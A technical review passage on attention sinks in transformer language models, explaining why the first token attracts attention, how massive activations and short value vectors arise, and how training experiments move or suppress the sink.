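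The most direct evidence that the first token's value vector plays an active role comes from an experiment by Cunningham and Muça Cirone in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B. They gradually scaled the vector down to zero on 128 texts of 1,024 tokens, and perplexity rose steadily, so the vector affects the model's predictions despite its small norm. In one head, they also found that short outputs lay outside the cone that contains 90% of the other value vectors, and that zeroing the first token's value moved these outputs inside it. This is largely because, without the first token's vector, the output is a scaled average of the other vectors and so usually points in a similar direction to them.

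The rise in perplexity does not prove that the vector helps by opposing the others, because heads could instead be using the BOS token to add a constant vector, or bias, that later layers have learned to expect. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) favors this explanation for models that process several kinds of media. In its experiments, increasing the component of each head's output along the sink's value vector, while keeping the output's length the same, improved performance. This suggests that the sink's direction is useful in itself. The average contribution weight of 0.142 also fits the bias explanation better, because a positive weight means that the first token adds to the layer's output on average.

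The finding that removing sinks barely turns the output concerned image sinks, which contribute far less than the first token, so it does not contradict an active role for the first token. In the same models, the first token's contribution was 38% to 66% as long as the output. If it was orthogonal to the rest of the output, removing it would turn the output by about 22 to 41 degrees. Such a turn may still matter little in heads with a very short output, which would explain why Fu and colleagues could safely zero the sink's value in heads with strong sinks.

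The loss they saw when they included the other heads fits both explanations, since a bias and an opposing vector can each matter at moderate attention weights. Removing only the part of the first token's value that points against the average of the other values could distinguish the two explanations. If opposition is what helps, this should raise perplexity about as much as zeroing the whole vector.

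## Why the sink forms at the first position

The first token attracts heavy attention even when it is a line break or a random word, so its meaning cannot be the reason. The usual explanation relies on three facts about its position. The causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself, with a weight of 1, so its vectors contain nothing from the rest of the text. Every later position can attend to it. The model also never has to predict it in training, because no text comes before it.

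### In what sense the first token is fixed

If every text starts with a BOS token, each head's key and value at position 1 are the same for every text. Without a BOS token, they depend only on the first token of the text. Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so position 1 could have 32,000 different vectors in each layer. Position 2 could have about a billion, one for each pair of tokens.

Trained models make the vectors at position 1 nearly the same across texts. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* compares these vectors in Llama-3.1-8B across 1,024 texts without a BOS token. After two layers, their cosine similarity with the average vector was close to 1, although the texts began with different words. RMSNorm removes differences in the vectors' length, so attention heads in later layers receive nearly the same vector whichever word comes first. The model has to learn to do this, but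 the causal mask makes it easier because position 1 can attend only to itself, so its vector depends on only one token.

### Training runs that move the sink

Gu and colleagues investigated what determines the sink's position by training small Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters on 5 billion tokens. In their standard model, 18.18% of heads had a sink at position 1, at a threshold of 0.3 and with texts of 64 tokens. They then changed one part of the training at a time:

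| Change in training | Where the sink formed |
|---|---|
| None | Position 1 (18.18%) |
| Random token at position 1 | Position 1 (27.03%) |
| Random token at position 2 | Position 1 (20.99%) |
| Random tokens at positions 1 and 2 | Position 2 (14.08%), with 1.98% at position 1 |
| Same token in every text at position 2 or 3 | The repeated token |
| No prediction of the first five tokens | One of those five tokens |
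| Sliding-window attention | Position 1, but no sink with small windows |
| No position encoding | Position 1 (20.35%) |

Sink strength can vary greatly between training runs of the same small model, so changes in the sink's position are more informative than differences of a few percentage points in its strength.

The sink can form without position encoding. In that case, only the causal mask distinguishes one position from another, so the mask must be enough for the model to find the first token. Models with position vectors can still use them, as in GPT2-XL, where the sink moves with the vector for position 1. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, trace the sink partly to how the first feed-forward network transforms these vectors.

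Being the earliest visible token is not enough to become a sink. With sliding-window attention, the earliest token that a late position can attend to is not the first token of the text. Gu and colleagues found that this earliest visible token typically did not become a sink, while the text's first token did. Visibility still matters, because no sink formed when the window was small.

Transformer-XL, an older model that reads text in blocks and carries information from one block to the next, has its sinks on punctuation and special tokens. Fu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Needs to Focus*, attribute this to how it was trained. The explanation is plausible, because the first token of a later block, unlike the first token of a text, can attend to a previous block.

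Randomizing the first token left the sink in place, as expected if that token's content doesn't matter. But randomizing the first two tokens moved the sink to position 2, even though position 1 was still visible to every other position and still attended only to itself. None of the three facts about position 1 predicts this move.

A token that is the same in every text can also become the sink, even though it can attend to the tokens before it. Fu, Song and colleagues found that a fixed token became the sink at position 2, but when they placed it at about position 16 or later, the first token was the sink again. A likely reason is that the first 15 positions cannot attend to a fixed token at position 16. If they use the first token instead, all later positions can use it too, and the model needs only one sink. The overall loss of visibility is a less likely reason, because 497 of the 512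 positions in a 512-token text can still attend to position 16.

### Models with and without a BOS token

Barbero and colleagues tested the role of the BOS token in models with about 120 million parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens. The loss in the table is the logarithm of perplexity.

| Training | Test text | Sink rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No BOS token | Without BOS | 65.15% | 2.70 |
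| BOS always at position 1 | With BOS | 90.84% | 2.69 |
| BOS always at position 1 | Without BOS | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| BOS before each document, attention only within documents | With BOS | 83.33% | 2.67 |
| BOS before each document, attention only within documents | Without BOS | 50.24% | 2.68 |

The model trained without a BOS token formed its sink on whatever token came first. Putting the end-of-document marker at the front of the test text in place of BOS made no difference (65.10%).

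When BOS always came first in training, the sink was stronger but depended on that token. Removing BOS eliminated the sink at position 1 and raised perplexity from about 15 to 1,900. Nothing in training had required this model to turn other first tokens into sinks. It had also never processed a text without BOS, and the unfamiliar input may account for some of the rise in perplexity.

In the last two rows, the model kept much of its sink without BOS, and its loss hardly changed. Its training text came in fixed-length chunks, so the model was probably trained on some chunks that started in the middle of a document, without BOS.

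A sink at the first token seems inevitable with ordinary training text, but not with every possible kind. Barbero and colleagues draw this conclusion for any arrangement of the training text, which fits their experiments, but Gu and colleagues moved the sink by putting random or fixed tokens near the start.

Large open models also differ in how much their sinks depend on BOS. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* reports that removing BOS lowered the sink rate from 87.45% to 1.87% in Mistral-7B, but only from 93.69% to 89.40% in Llama-3.1-8B. The drop in Llama was confined to the first two layers, and from the third layer on, the rates were 95.39% with BOS and 95.35% without it.

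The paper attributes Mistral's behavior to sliding-window attention, which would have hidden the BOS token from later positions in training. This explanation is doubtful, because Gu and colleagues' small models with window attention did form a sink on an ordinary first token. Mistral behaves like the model that Barbero and colleagues trained with BOS always at position 1, so similar training data could explain its behavior.

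Mistral's loss on these texts of at most 64 tokens fell slightly without the sink at position 1, from 2.44 to 2.39. A missing first-token sink therefore does not always cause the large increase in loss seen in the 120-million-parameter model. Mistral may have had a sink at another position, but the paper reports the sink rate only for position 1.

### The exemption from prediction

A model uses the vector at position 1 to predict token 2, so whether it also has to predict token 1 does not directly constrain that vector. The fact that the model never has to predict token 1 is therefore a weaker reason for the sink than it may seem.

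Language models are not trained to predict the first token. Gu and colleagues tested whether this exemption matters by extending it to the first five tokens. The sink then formed on one of the five, but not always the first. This suggests that exempt tokens make good sinks, but the change also meant that the model no longer had to predict anything from positions 1 to 4. The experiment therefore does not show whether a token makes a good sink because the model does not have to predict it or because the model does not have to predict the next token from it.

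*What Makes Position Zero Special?* argues that having to predict token 2 slows the sink's formation. With BOS at position 1, this prediction is the same for every text and depends only on how often each word begins a text. Without BOS, it depends on the first word and is harder to learn. In models with one billion parameters, the sink rate after 20 billion training tokens was 36.33% with BOS and 10.34% without. After 100 billion tokens, the model without BOS had caught up, with a rate of 79.89% compared with 76.58% for the model with BOS.

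The delay may also occur because a model without BOS first has to learn to make thousands of different first-token vectors alike, which would take time even if it never had to predict token 2.

A more direct test in the same paper removed the prediction at the BOS position from the training loss. If that prediction hinders the sink, removing it should raise the sink rate. The sink rate rose from 33.24% to 57.31% at one learning rate but fell at the other two, from 54.11% to 50.56% and from 67.97% to 54.92%, so the evidence that prediction interferes with the sink is weak.

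### How heads can find the first token

Heads can reliably single out the first token only if its vector differs from those of other tokens. It isn't enough that more positions can attend to the first token than to any other, because a token's key does not encode how many positions can attend to it.

In a model that always starts with BOS, the token's embedding can provide this difference. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, describe another source, which requires neither BOS nor position encoding. Every later position averages several value vectors, while the first position keeps its own value vector unchanged. Suppose the value vectors in a head are unrelated to each other, and each entry has mean 0 and variance σ². The variance of each entry of the head's output is then

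Var(oᵢ) = σ² Σ aᵢⱼ², summed over all j ≤ i

In an untrained model, the attention weights are nearly equal, so each weight at position i is about 1/i and the variance of the attention output is about σ²/i. The variance is σ² at position 1, half of that at position 2, and 1% of it at position 100. Li, Tong and colleagues measured the outputs of an untrained attention layer at 32 positions, and the standard deviation followed the predicted 1/√i almost exactly. The first token's output therefore has an unusually high variance even before training.

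The difference is smaller in trained models. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* reports the length of the first layer's attention output in Llama-3.1-8B, using texts without BOS. It was 0.87 at position 1, 0.82 at position 2 and 0.59 at position 65. A decline in proportion to 1/√i would have reduced it to 0.11 at position 65. The decline is smaller partly because the value vectors share a common direction, which averaging does not remove. If each value vector has length 1 and a cosine of α with that direction, the expected squared length of the output is

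α² + (1 − α²) Σ aᵢⱼ²

Averaging reduces only the second part, which comes from what is specific to each token.

Length alone is a poor way to tell position 1 from position 2. The lengths at these positions differed by 6% in Llama-3.1-8B and by only 1% in Llama-3.2-1B (1.04 and 1.03). Yet Khalil, in *The Singular Anchor*, found that the first token attracts far more attention than the next few tokens in GPT-2, Llama and Mistral models.

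Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, tested the averaging explanation by preventing the token at position 11 in Llama-2-7B from attending to any earlier token. They left the attention of later tokens unchanged. That token became a sink, and the same intervention also produced a sink in Llama-3-8B.

This is the strongest evidence that a token becomes a sink by attending only to itself. The token at position 11 was not at the start of the text, and the ten tokens before it could not attend to it. But the experiment used models that had already learned to form a sink, so it shows how they identify a sink token, not why training gave them this ability.

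In a second experiment, Li, Jiang and colleagues changed the attention output o of the same token without changing the mask. With μ as the average value vector, they replaced o by

μ + λ(o − μ)

Increasing λ turned the token into a sink, but multiplying the whole output by λ did not. The second output, λo, equals λμ + λ(o − μ), so both outputs contain the same enlarged difference from the average, λ(o − μ). Multiplying the whole output also enlarges the average, so the vector's direction does not change. Whether a token becomes a sink therefore seems to depend on how large the token-specific part of its attention output is relative to the part it shares with other tokens.

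A BOS token's output is the same for every text, so its variance across texts is zero, yet it is usually a strong sink. Li, Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring variance on random tokens. On this reading, the distance between a single token's output and the average matters, and that distance can be large even when the output is constant.

A feed-forward network in an early layer then amplifies this first difference into a massive activation, which later heads can detect easily. The change may involve more than one extreme entry. Yang and Song found a broader change in the residual stream two to three layers before the sink forms, and editing it altered the sink in later layers.

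Averaging explains several results that visibility does not. The oldest token in a sliding window has already mixed in information from earlier tokens, so it does not look like a first token. The sink disappears in text that repeats one token because averaging leaves every copy looking like the first. Fu, Song and colleagues report that GPT-OSS keeps its sink on such text. The model's learned softmax term takes a smaller share of the attention as the number of copies grows, so the attention output differs between positions even though the tokens are identical.

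This explanation is incomplete. A fixed token at position 2 can become the sink even though its output is an average, probably because its embedding is easy to recognize. When positions 1 and 2 both held random tokens, the sink moved to position 2, although by this explanation position 1 should still have stood out more.

### Training without the difference in variance

If averaging causes the sink to form at position 1, correcting for it during training should prevent the sink. Li, Tong and colleagues tried two corrections in a 12-layer Llama-style model with a maximum text length of 2,048 tokens. Multiplying the attention output at position i by √i lowered the sink rate considerably, and multiplying it by √(i/2,048) reduced the rate to nearly zero. Both models still predicted text about as well as the standard model. Their perplexities on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles,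 were 21.95 and 21.02 respectively, compared with 21.33 for the standard model.

These results support a causal role for averaging, but the two corrections differ only by a constant factor of about 45. Both equalize the positions in the same way, so the averaging explanation does not predict that one should work better. The more effective correction also shrinks attention outputs throughout the texts of 32 to 512 tokens used to measure the sink, multiplying them by 0.022 at position 1 and by 0.5 at position 512. This could have contributed to the lower sink rate.

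Li, Jiang and colleagues instead applied RMSNorm to each head's output before the output matrix. In models with 152 million parameters, this suppressed the sink and lowered the average validation loss over four training runs from 2.781 to 2.742. But the change also prevents a head from producing a short output by attending to a short value vector, because RMSNorm scales the output back up. It may therefore have suppressed the sink by stopping it from helping heads stay inactive, rather than by making the first token stand out less.

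## How one token gets a large attention weight and a small value

Because the first token attends only to itself, its vector differs slightly from the others after the earliest attention layers. A feed-forward network in one of the next layers turns this small difference into massive activations, which are a few enormous entries in the vector. In most current models, these entries largely determine both the first token's key and its value.

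### Massive activations

Two papers described the phenomenon in February 2024. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call an entry of the residual stream massive if its size is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In a short text with about 40,000 entries in one layer of LLaMA2-7B, at most four met this definition. The values below are averages over 100 texts:

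| | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 1415 and 2533 | 2100 and 4743 |
| Two largest entries | 2,557 and −1,507 | −1,278 and −788 |
| Layer where they appear | 2 | 4 |
| Tokens | First token, first period or newline | First token only |

The values hardly depend on the text. In LLaMA2-13B, their standard deviation was about 1% of the mean.

In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) approached the same phenomenon by asking which directions of the residual stream matter for predicting words. Cancedda called a direction "dark" if it was among the 5% with the least effect on a model's final scores for the words in its vocabulary. In LLaMA2-13B, the feed-forward network of the fourth layer writes a very long vector into the BOS token's residual stream, almost entirely in dark directions, and the last few layers erase it. Sun, Chen and colleagues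 saw the massive activations appear in the same fourth layer.

Removing the components along the dark directions from every token after a given layer made the model's predictions much worse. To find out which tokens mattered, Cancedda swapped these components between texts instead of deleting them. The swap changes every token except BOS, whose vector is the same in all texts. It did not cause the same damage, but deleting the components from BOS alone did. The model's text also tended to become repetitive without these components.

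### How a feed-forward network produces them

The feed-forward network in Llama models multiplies two functions of its input x, entry by entry, before a final matrix maps the product back to the residual stream:

FFN(x) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B it barely alters the vector of a token that is about to develop massive activations. The network then multiplies two linear functions, so its output grows with the square of the input's projection. In the affected dimensions, a single direction s accounts for nearly all of the result:

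FFN(x)ₖ ≈ cₖ (s · x)² = cₖ n cos²(s, x)

Here cₖ is a constant for dimension k, s has length 1, and x has length √n because RMSNorm has rescaled it. (The paper prints the last expression without the squares, apparently by mistake.) A token whose cosine with s is 0.5 gets an output 100 times as large as one whose cosine is 0.05. All affected dimensions share nearly the same s, which explains why their entries become massive together and in fixed proportions.

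In the same model, Li, Jiang and colleagues traced much of this to one of the network's 11,008 hidden units, number 7890 in the second layer. The first token activates it strongly and later tokens hardly at all. Most of the unit's outgoing weights are near zero, but a few are large, including the one to dimension 2533. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single entry of the network's input controls the whole process. The entry's position is fixed in each model, and massive activations appear when its value is large enough or, in some models, small enough.

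This can happen to almost any token in first position. Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed each of Llama 2 7B's 32,000 vocabulary items at position 1, and 31,887 of them developed massive activations. In the seven models they tested, the exceptions were mainly rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed during training. The token at position 1 can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always 1. The attention layer therefore applies the same linear map to it in every text, and this map turns the token's vector toward s. The same can happen to periods and newlines because many early heads at those tokens attend mostly to the token itself.

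The entries persist because layers only add to the residual stream, and most later layers add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller in these dimensions. One or a few layers near the end then add roughly the opposite values and cancel the entries.

### A nearly constant key and value

Attention heads read the residual stream after RMSNorm. If x is the first token's residual stream vector and g the gain, entry i of the vector they read is

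x̃ᵢ = gᵢ √n xᵢ / ‖x‖

In LLaMA2-13B, x has n = 5,120 entries. With massive entries of −1,278 and −788, its length is about 1,501 and its root mean square is about 21. Before the gain is applied, normalization turns the two massive entries into −60.9 and −37.6, and an ordinary entry of 0.4 into 0.019. If the other 5,118 normalized entries were all 0.019 in size, their combined length would be 1.4, compared with 71.5 for the two massive ones.

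The first token's key and value are therefore approximately

k₁ ≈ Σ x̃ᵢ W_K[i] and v₁ ≈ Σ x̃ᵢ W_V[i], summed over the massive dimensions

W_K[i] and W_V[i] are the i-th rows of the head's key and value matrices. With two massive dimensions, the first token's key and value are each a sum of two rows in nearly fixed proportions, and the other 5,118 rows contribute almost nothing. The key and value are therefore almost the same whichever word comes first. Rotary embedding does not change this, because it rotates every key at position 1 in the same way.

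Measurements support the derivation. In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the vectors of tokens with massive activations varied before the feed-forward step but had pairwise cosine similarities close to 1 afterward. The keys of these tokens typically varied along only one or two dimensions, although each head has 128 dimensions. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the sinks' contribution to the attention output was nearly identical at all later positions and very similar across texts.

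### Why the value is short

Because RMSNorm removes its length, a huge residual stream vector does not imply a long value. But concentrating the vector in two dimensions does not in itself make the value short. Suppose the entries of the value matrix are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance τ², and the gain is 1. A normalized vector has squared length n, so each of the d entries of its value has variance nτ², and the expected squared length of the value is

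E‖v‖² = d n τ²

With random weights, the first token's value would have ordinary length on average, whether the vector it is computed from has two large entries or 5,120 moderate ones. Training must therefore have produced the much shorter values that *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* reports.

With two massive dimensions, the value is the sum of two vectors, p = x̃₁W_V[1] and r = x̃₂W_V[2], if we number those dimensions 1 and 2. Its squared length is

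‖v₁‖² ≈ ‖p‖² + ‖r‖² + 2 p · r

The sum is small if both vectors are short or if they nearly cancel. Short vectors require short rows in the value matrix or a small gain in those dimensions. Cancellation requires rows that point in nearly opposite directions, after accounting for the signs of the massive entries, and whose lengths offset the fixed ratio between those entries.

The gain is less flexible than the value matrix because all heads in a layer share it, and it affects keys and queries as well as values. A small gain in the massive dimensions would therefore shorten the first token's key along with its value. Gu and colleagues found that both are much shorter than average in LLaMA3-8B, although the token's residual stream vector is far longer than the others from an early layer on. A small gain could explain this, but so could short rows in the key and value matrices. The gain also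 cannot fall to zero without removing the massive entries from the heads' input. In LLaMA2-13B, the gain for dimension 2100 is an outlier, and Sun, Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which setting such outliers to zero severely damaged models.

Small experiments by Fesser and colleagues confirm that a sink's value norm depends on the task and need not be small. They trained a single attention head to output zero for some tokens and copy the others. Whenever the output had to be zero, the head learned to attend to a token whose value norm approached zero. They also trained a two-layer model to add a rotated copy of one token to every position. This model formed a sink with a similar attention pattern, but the sink's value norm was about 5.5, like those of other tokens.

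### Why the short key attracts attention

A short key is a disadvantage for a token that receives most of the attention. The score is

q · k₁ / √d = ‖q‖ ‖k₁‖ cos(q, k₁) / √d

so halving the key's length halves the score if the angle stays the same. Gu and colleagues measured the parts separately in LLaMA3-8B. The product of the two lengths was comparatively small for the first token, but the cosine was much larger than for other tokens and more than made up for it. The key points toward the queries of later positions.

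Suppose an attention head has 128-dimensional keys and a query of length 20. The first token's key has length 5 and a cosine of 0.5 with the query, so its score is 4.4. The 999 other keys have length 15 and a cosine of −0.2, so they each score −5.3. The first token then receives 94% of the attention, even though its key is a third as long as the others. If the other keys were at right angles to the query, their scores would be 0 and the first token would receive only 8%.

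Since a short key limits how high the first token's own score can go, a strong sink also depends on other tokens having low scores. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that after massive activations appeared in LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-13B and Phi-2, average scores were slightly positive for tokens with these activations and often negative for the rest.

The first token's key is nearly constant in every head, but not every head has a sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues compared a typical sink head with one that had no sink. Queries in the sink head were closer to the first token's key than to other keys, while those in the other head were about equally close to both. Each head's query and key matrices therefore determine how much attention the first token's key receives.

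An intervention in GPT-2 small tests this alignment. The model's massive activation is largest in dimension 447, where it reaches about 3,000 at the BOS token. Raising this entry by a small amount δ after normalization changes the attention score by δ q · W_K[447] / √d. The attention weight therefore rises if the query's dot product with row 447 of the key matrix is positive, and falls if it is negative. On a short prompt, an increase of 0.1 raised attention to BOS in 99.9% of head and position combinations in layers 4 to 11, counting from 0. Lowering the entry had the opposite effect.

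Nearly all queries in these layers point toward the same key row, even in heads with different functions. One reason is that the residual stream vectors at different positions are similar, often with cosines above 0.5. A step of 0.1 is small, so this test can't show whether the sink would remain if the entry were removed entirely.

### Removing massive activations from trained models

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this by setting the massive activations to zero in the layer where they first appear, and separately by fixing them at their average values. The rest of the network then ran as usual. Accuracy below is the average over five question-answering and reasoning benchmarks:

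| | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Changing at most four massive activations was enough to ruin LLaMA2-7B's performance, while setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero did no harm. The models depend on the massive activations but not on their small variations between texts, as expected if these activations produce a constant key and value.

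Setting the entries to zero also changes the direction of the vector that the heads read, which makes the result harder to interpret. RMSNorm rescales what remains to the usual length, so the small entries that had been negligible now make up the whole vector, and both the key and the value change. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, raise this objection to many interventions on trained models, because they alter magnitude and direction together. The collapse shows that these models rely on the entries, but training experiments are needed to find out whether a model could form a sink without them.

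### Training sinks without massive activations

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with seven billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, changing one component at a time. They measured the sink rate with the usual threshold of 0.3 and texts of 64 tokens, but counted sinks at any position in the first half of the text.

| Model | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
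| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra RMSNorm after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Extra RMSNorm, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Attention layers instead of feed-forward networks | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |

An extra RMSNorm on block outputs limits how much a block can add to any one entry, so a single feed-forward network can no longer add a value in the thousands. With this change, the largest activation fell by 86%, but the sink rate hardly changed. In Gemma-2-2B, which also normalizes block outputs, massive activations grow gradually over many layers.

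DynamicTanh provides the strongest evidence that sinks can form in another way. It squashes each entry separately, so one enormous entry cannot shrink the others as it does under RMSNorm. The derivation of the near-constant key therefore no longer applies, but the model with DynamicTanh had a higher sink rate than the standard model. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also inspected the attention patterns, because the sink rate does not identify which token is the sink, and found that it was still the first token.

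The size of the heads mattered more. With only 8 numbers per head instead of 128, the sink rate fell to 4.1%. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that a sink requires separating the first token's key from all other keys, which is easier with more dimensions. But the smaller heads also reduced the total attention capacity, and perplexity rose to 11.3. When they kept the total constant by using 512 heads of size 8, the sink rate was still only 11.0%, which supports their explanation.

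A model also has less need for massive activations if it has another source of a constant key and value. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model in which each head had an extra learned key and value that belonged to no token. The massive activations disappeared, performance stayed the same, and most of the attention went to the extra keys.

Two simpler additions did not remove massive activations. Softmax-off-by-one probably failed because a head cannot vary the all-zero key's score with the query. Adding a learned constant vector to the attention output may have failed because the vector supplies a fixed value but no key to receive unused attention.

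### Gradient sinks

Massive activations are larger than they need to be to form a nearly constant key. In the LLaMA2-13B example, the normalized vector has a cosine of 0.9998 with the direction of the two massive entries. If those entries were ten times smaller, the cosine would still be 0.98, so most of their size has little effect on the input to the attention heads.

Chen and colleagues look for the reason in training, where the model computes gradients backward from the prediction error. A value vector affects every position that attends to it, so its gradient combines the gradients gₜ from the head's output at all those positions:

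gradient of v₁ = Σ aₜ₁ gₜ, summed over all positions t

Suppose 1,000 positions each give the first token a weight of 0.8. If their gradients all have length 1 and point the same way, the first token's value receives a gradient of length 800. If the gradients point in unrelated directions, its expected length is still about 25. The other 999 tokens share the remaining attention, so each receives a total weight of about 0.2 on average.

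Chen and colleagues call this concentration of gradient at the first token a "gradient sink". They measured it at the normalized input to attention in Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B, and in smaller models of their own. The gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 tokens. In a one-billion-parameter model, most of the excess came through the value and a smaller part through the key. The first token's query contributed nothing, because that token can attend only to itself, with a weight of 1 whatever the query is.

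RMSNorm reduces this gradient before it reaches earlier layers. Since normalization removes the length of x, a given change in x matters less when x is long. Chen and colleagues prove that RMSNorm multiplies the gradient's length by at most

max |gᵢ| / RMS(x)

where gᵢ is again the gain. The root mean square of 21 in the LLaMA2-13B example is about 50 times that of a token whose entries all have size 0.4, so this limit is 50 times lower for the first token. The reduction is of the same order as the excess gradients measured in the other models. Massive activations could thus keep the sink from disturbing training in earlier layers.

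To test this, Chen and colleagues trained models with V-scale, a change to the value path that reduces the gradients a sink receives. At both model sizes, attention sinks remained and became slightly stronger in several layers, while the first token's residual stream vector became clearly shorter. V-scale also shortens values in the forward computation, which could have affected the result, but a control that changed only the gradients still kept the sinks and suppressed massive activations.

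This is good evidence that gradient pressure helps make massive activations large, at least in Llama-style models of up to one billion parameters. It also shows that the first token's values can stay short, and its contribution small, without an enormous residual stream vector. The first token attends only to itself, so its attention output consists entirely of its own values, and that output became somewhat shorter with V-scale.

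*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) shows that gating the attention output also reduces the gradient that reaches a sink's value. But gating weakens the sink too, and the paper cites a drop in first-token attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. Gated models therefore cannot show whether the first token's vector stays shorter because of the smaller gradients or because there is hardly any sink left.

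### Whether massive activations come before the sink

In many trained models, massive activations and attention sinks appear in an order consistent with the activations helping to cause the sinks. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) compared the layer where activation size jumped most to the layer where attention to BOS jumped most. The jump in activation size came two layers earlier in GPT-2, one layer earlier in Pythia and in the same layer in Llama. The paper also held the three largest dimensions at zero or at their median throughout the network, and concluded that the causal relationship depends on the architecture.

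*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise finds that sinks appear after massive activations, and argues that the first token's nearly constant vector causes the sinks, rather than the softmax. That conclusion fits standard trained models but is too general, because the DynamicTanh model formed sinks without this mechanism.

Qwen3-8B is an exception even among standard models. Its sink forms at layer 3 or 7 (counting from 0), depending on the prompt, but Yang and Song found that the massive activation appeared at layer 6 in both cases. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also located the feed-forward network that produces it at layer 6. For the 10 of 50 prompts where the sink formed at layer 3, the massive activation came too late to have caused the sink's first appearance.

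Yang and Song measured the broader change that precedes the sink by computing the singular values of a matrix containing every token's vector. These values describe how the variation between tokens is spread over different directions. Among prompts at the same layer of the same model, adding the singular values to the current attention pattern improved predictions of whether a sink would form in the next layer, raising average precision from 0.857 to 0.913 (1 is perfect). Simple measures of how large or concentrated the activations were did not account for the improvement.

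The edits changed only these singular values, after a layer's attention step. In Qwen2.5, the next layer's attention to the first token changed in the same direction as its query-key scores in 97.7% of cases, so the edit seems to work at least partly through the match between queries and the first key. But the effects were small. Compared with random edits of the same size, sink strength fell by 0.008 in Qwen2.5 and 0.015 in GLM-Z1, and rose by 0.056 in GPT-OSS.

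## How training produces the sink and the small value together

An untrained model spreads its attention almost evenly, and its first token has a value vector of ordinary length. Both change during training, and Guo, Pai and colleagues argue that the changes strengthen each other, which they call "mutual reinforcement". Training raises the first token's attention weight when its value vector doesn't worsen the model's predictions, and shortens that vector when the weight is large. They worked this out on a toy task simple enough to analyze mathematically, then compared the result with copies of a real model saved at different points in training.

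### The Bigram-Backcopy task

Each text in the task starts with a BOS token, followed by symbols from a vocabulary of 64. Usually the next symbol depends only on the current one, with probabilities estimated from neighboring characters in Shakespeare. The three most frequent symbols ("t", "e" and the space) are triggers. After a trigger, the next symbol repeats the one before the trigger, so "at" is followed by "a".

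The model has one attention head and one feed-forward network. The feed-forward network processes only the current symbol, which is enough to predict what follows an ordinary symbol. Predicting what follows a trigger requires the head, because the answer is the symbol before the trigger. After training, the head attended to the preceding symbol at triggers and mostly to BOS at ordinary symbols. The BOS token had the shortest value vector.

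Guo, Pai and colleagues confirmed this division of labor by zeroing each part's output. Without the feed-forward network, predictions after ordinary symbols fell almost to chance, while copying remained well above chance. Removing the head made copying worse than chance but didn't affect predictions after ordinary symbols.

At an ordinary symbol the feed-forward network's prediction is already right, so adding a copied symbol's value vector would make it worse. The head can't avoid this by shortening every value vector, because it needs them for copying after triggers. It doesn't need the BOS token's value vector for copying, so that vector can shrink.

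### How the score and the value affect each other

The feedback follows from the formula behind the implicit gate. With a as the first token's attention weight, v₁ as its value vector and v̄ as the weighted average of the others, a head's output is a v₁ + (1 − a) v̄. Raising the first token's score by a small amount δ raises a by a(1 − a)δ, so the output changes by

a(1 − a)(v₁ − v̄) δ

Training raises the score if adding v₁ gives a lower prediction error than adding v̄. In the toy task, adding v̄ at ordinary symbols increases the error, so v₁ only has to leave the error unchanged.

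The other half of the feedback acts on the value vector. As with gradient sinks, the gradient that reaches v₁ from a position is proportional to the attention weight a, so the same error produces a gradient 90 times as large when a is 0.9 as when it is 0.01.

This argument doesn't depend on the details of copying. According to Guo, Pai and colleagues, it requires that the model predict well without the head on some inputs and that most tokens' value vectors be useful on others, so that training cannot remove them.

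### What the theorem proves

The theorem concerns a simplified version of the toy model. Its feed-forward network already gives the correct probabilities after ordinary symbols, and each value vector adds directly to the scores of the 64 vocabulary symbols. The value vector of symbol k raises only that symbol's own score, by ξₖ. If BOS has an attention score of α, and the M other tokens all have a score of 0, the head adds

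e^α / (e^α + M) · β + Σ Mₖ ξₖ / (e^α + M) · eₖ, summed over the symbols k

Here β is the BOS token's value vector, Mₖ is the number of times symbol k occurs, and eₖ has a 1 in entry k and zeros elsewhere. Training changes only β and the BOS scores, one for each attending symbol, by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The theorem assumes that every symbol occurs with positive probability, that no ξₖ is negative, and that the products Mₖξₖ are not all equal.

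The first part of the theorem fixes β as a vector with equal entries. The BOS score then grows with the logarithm of training time t:

α(t) = ½ ln t + r(t), where r(t) stays bounded

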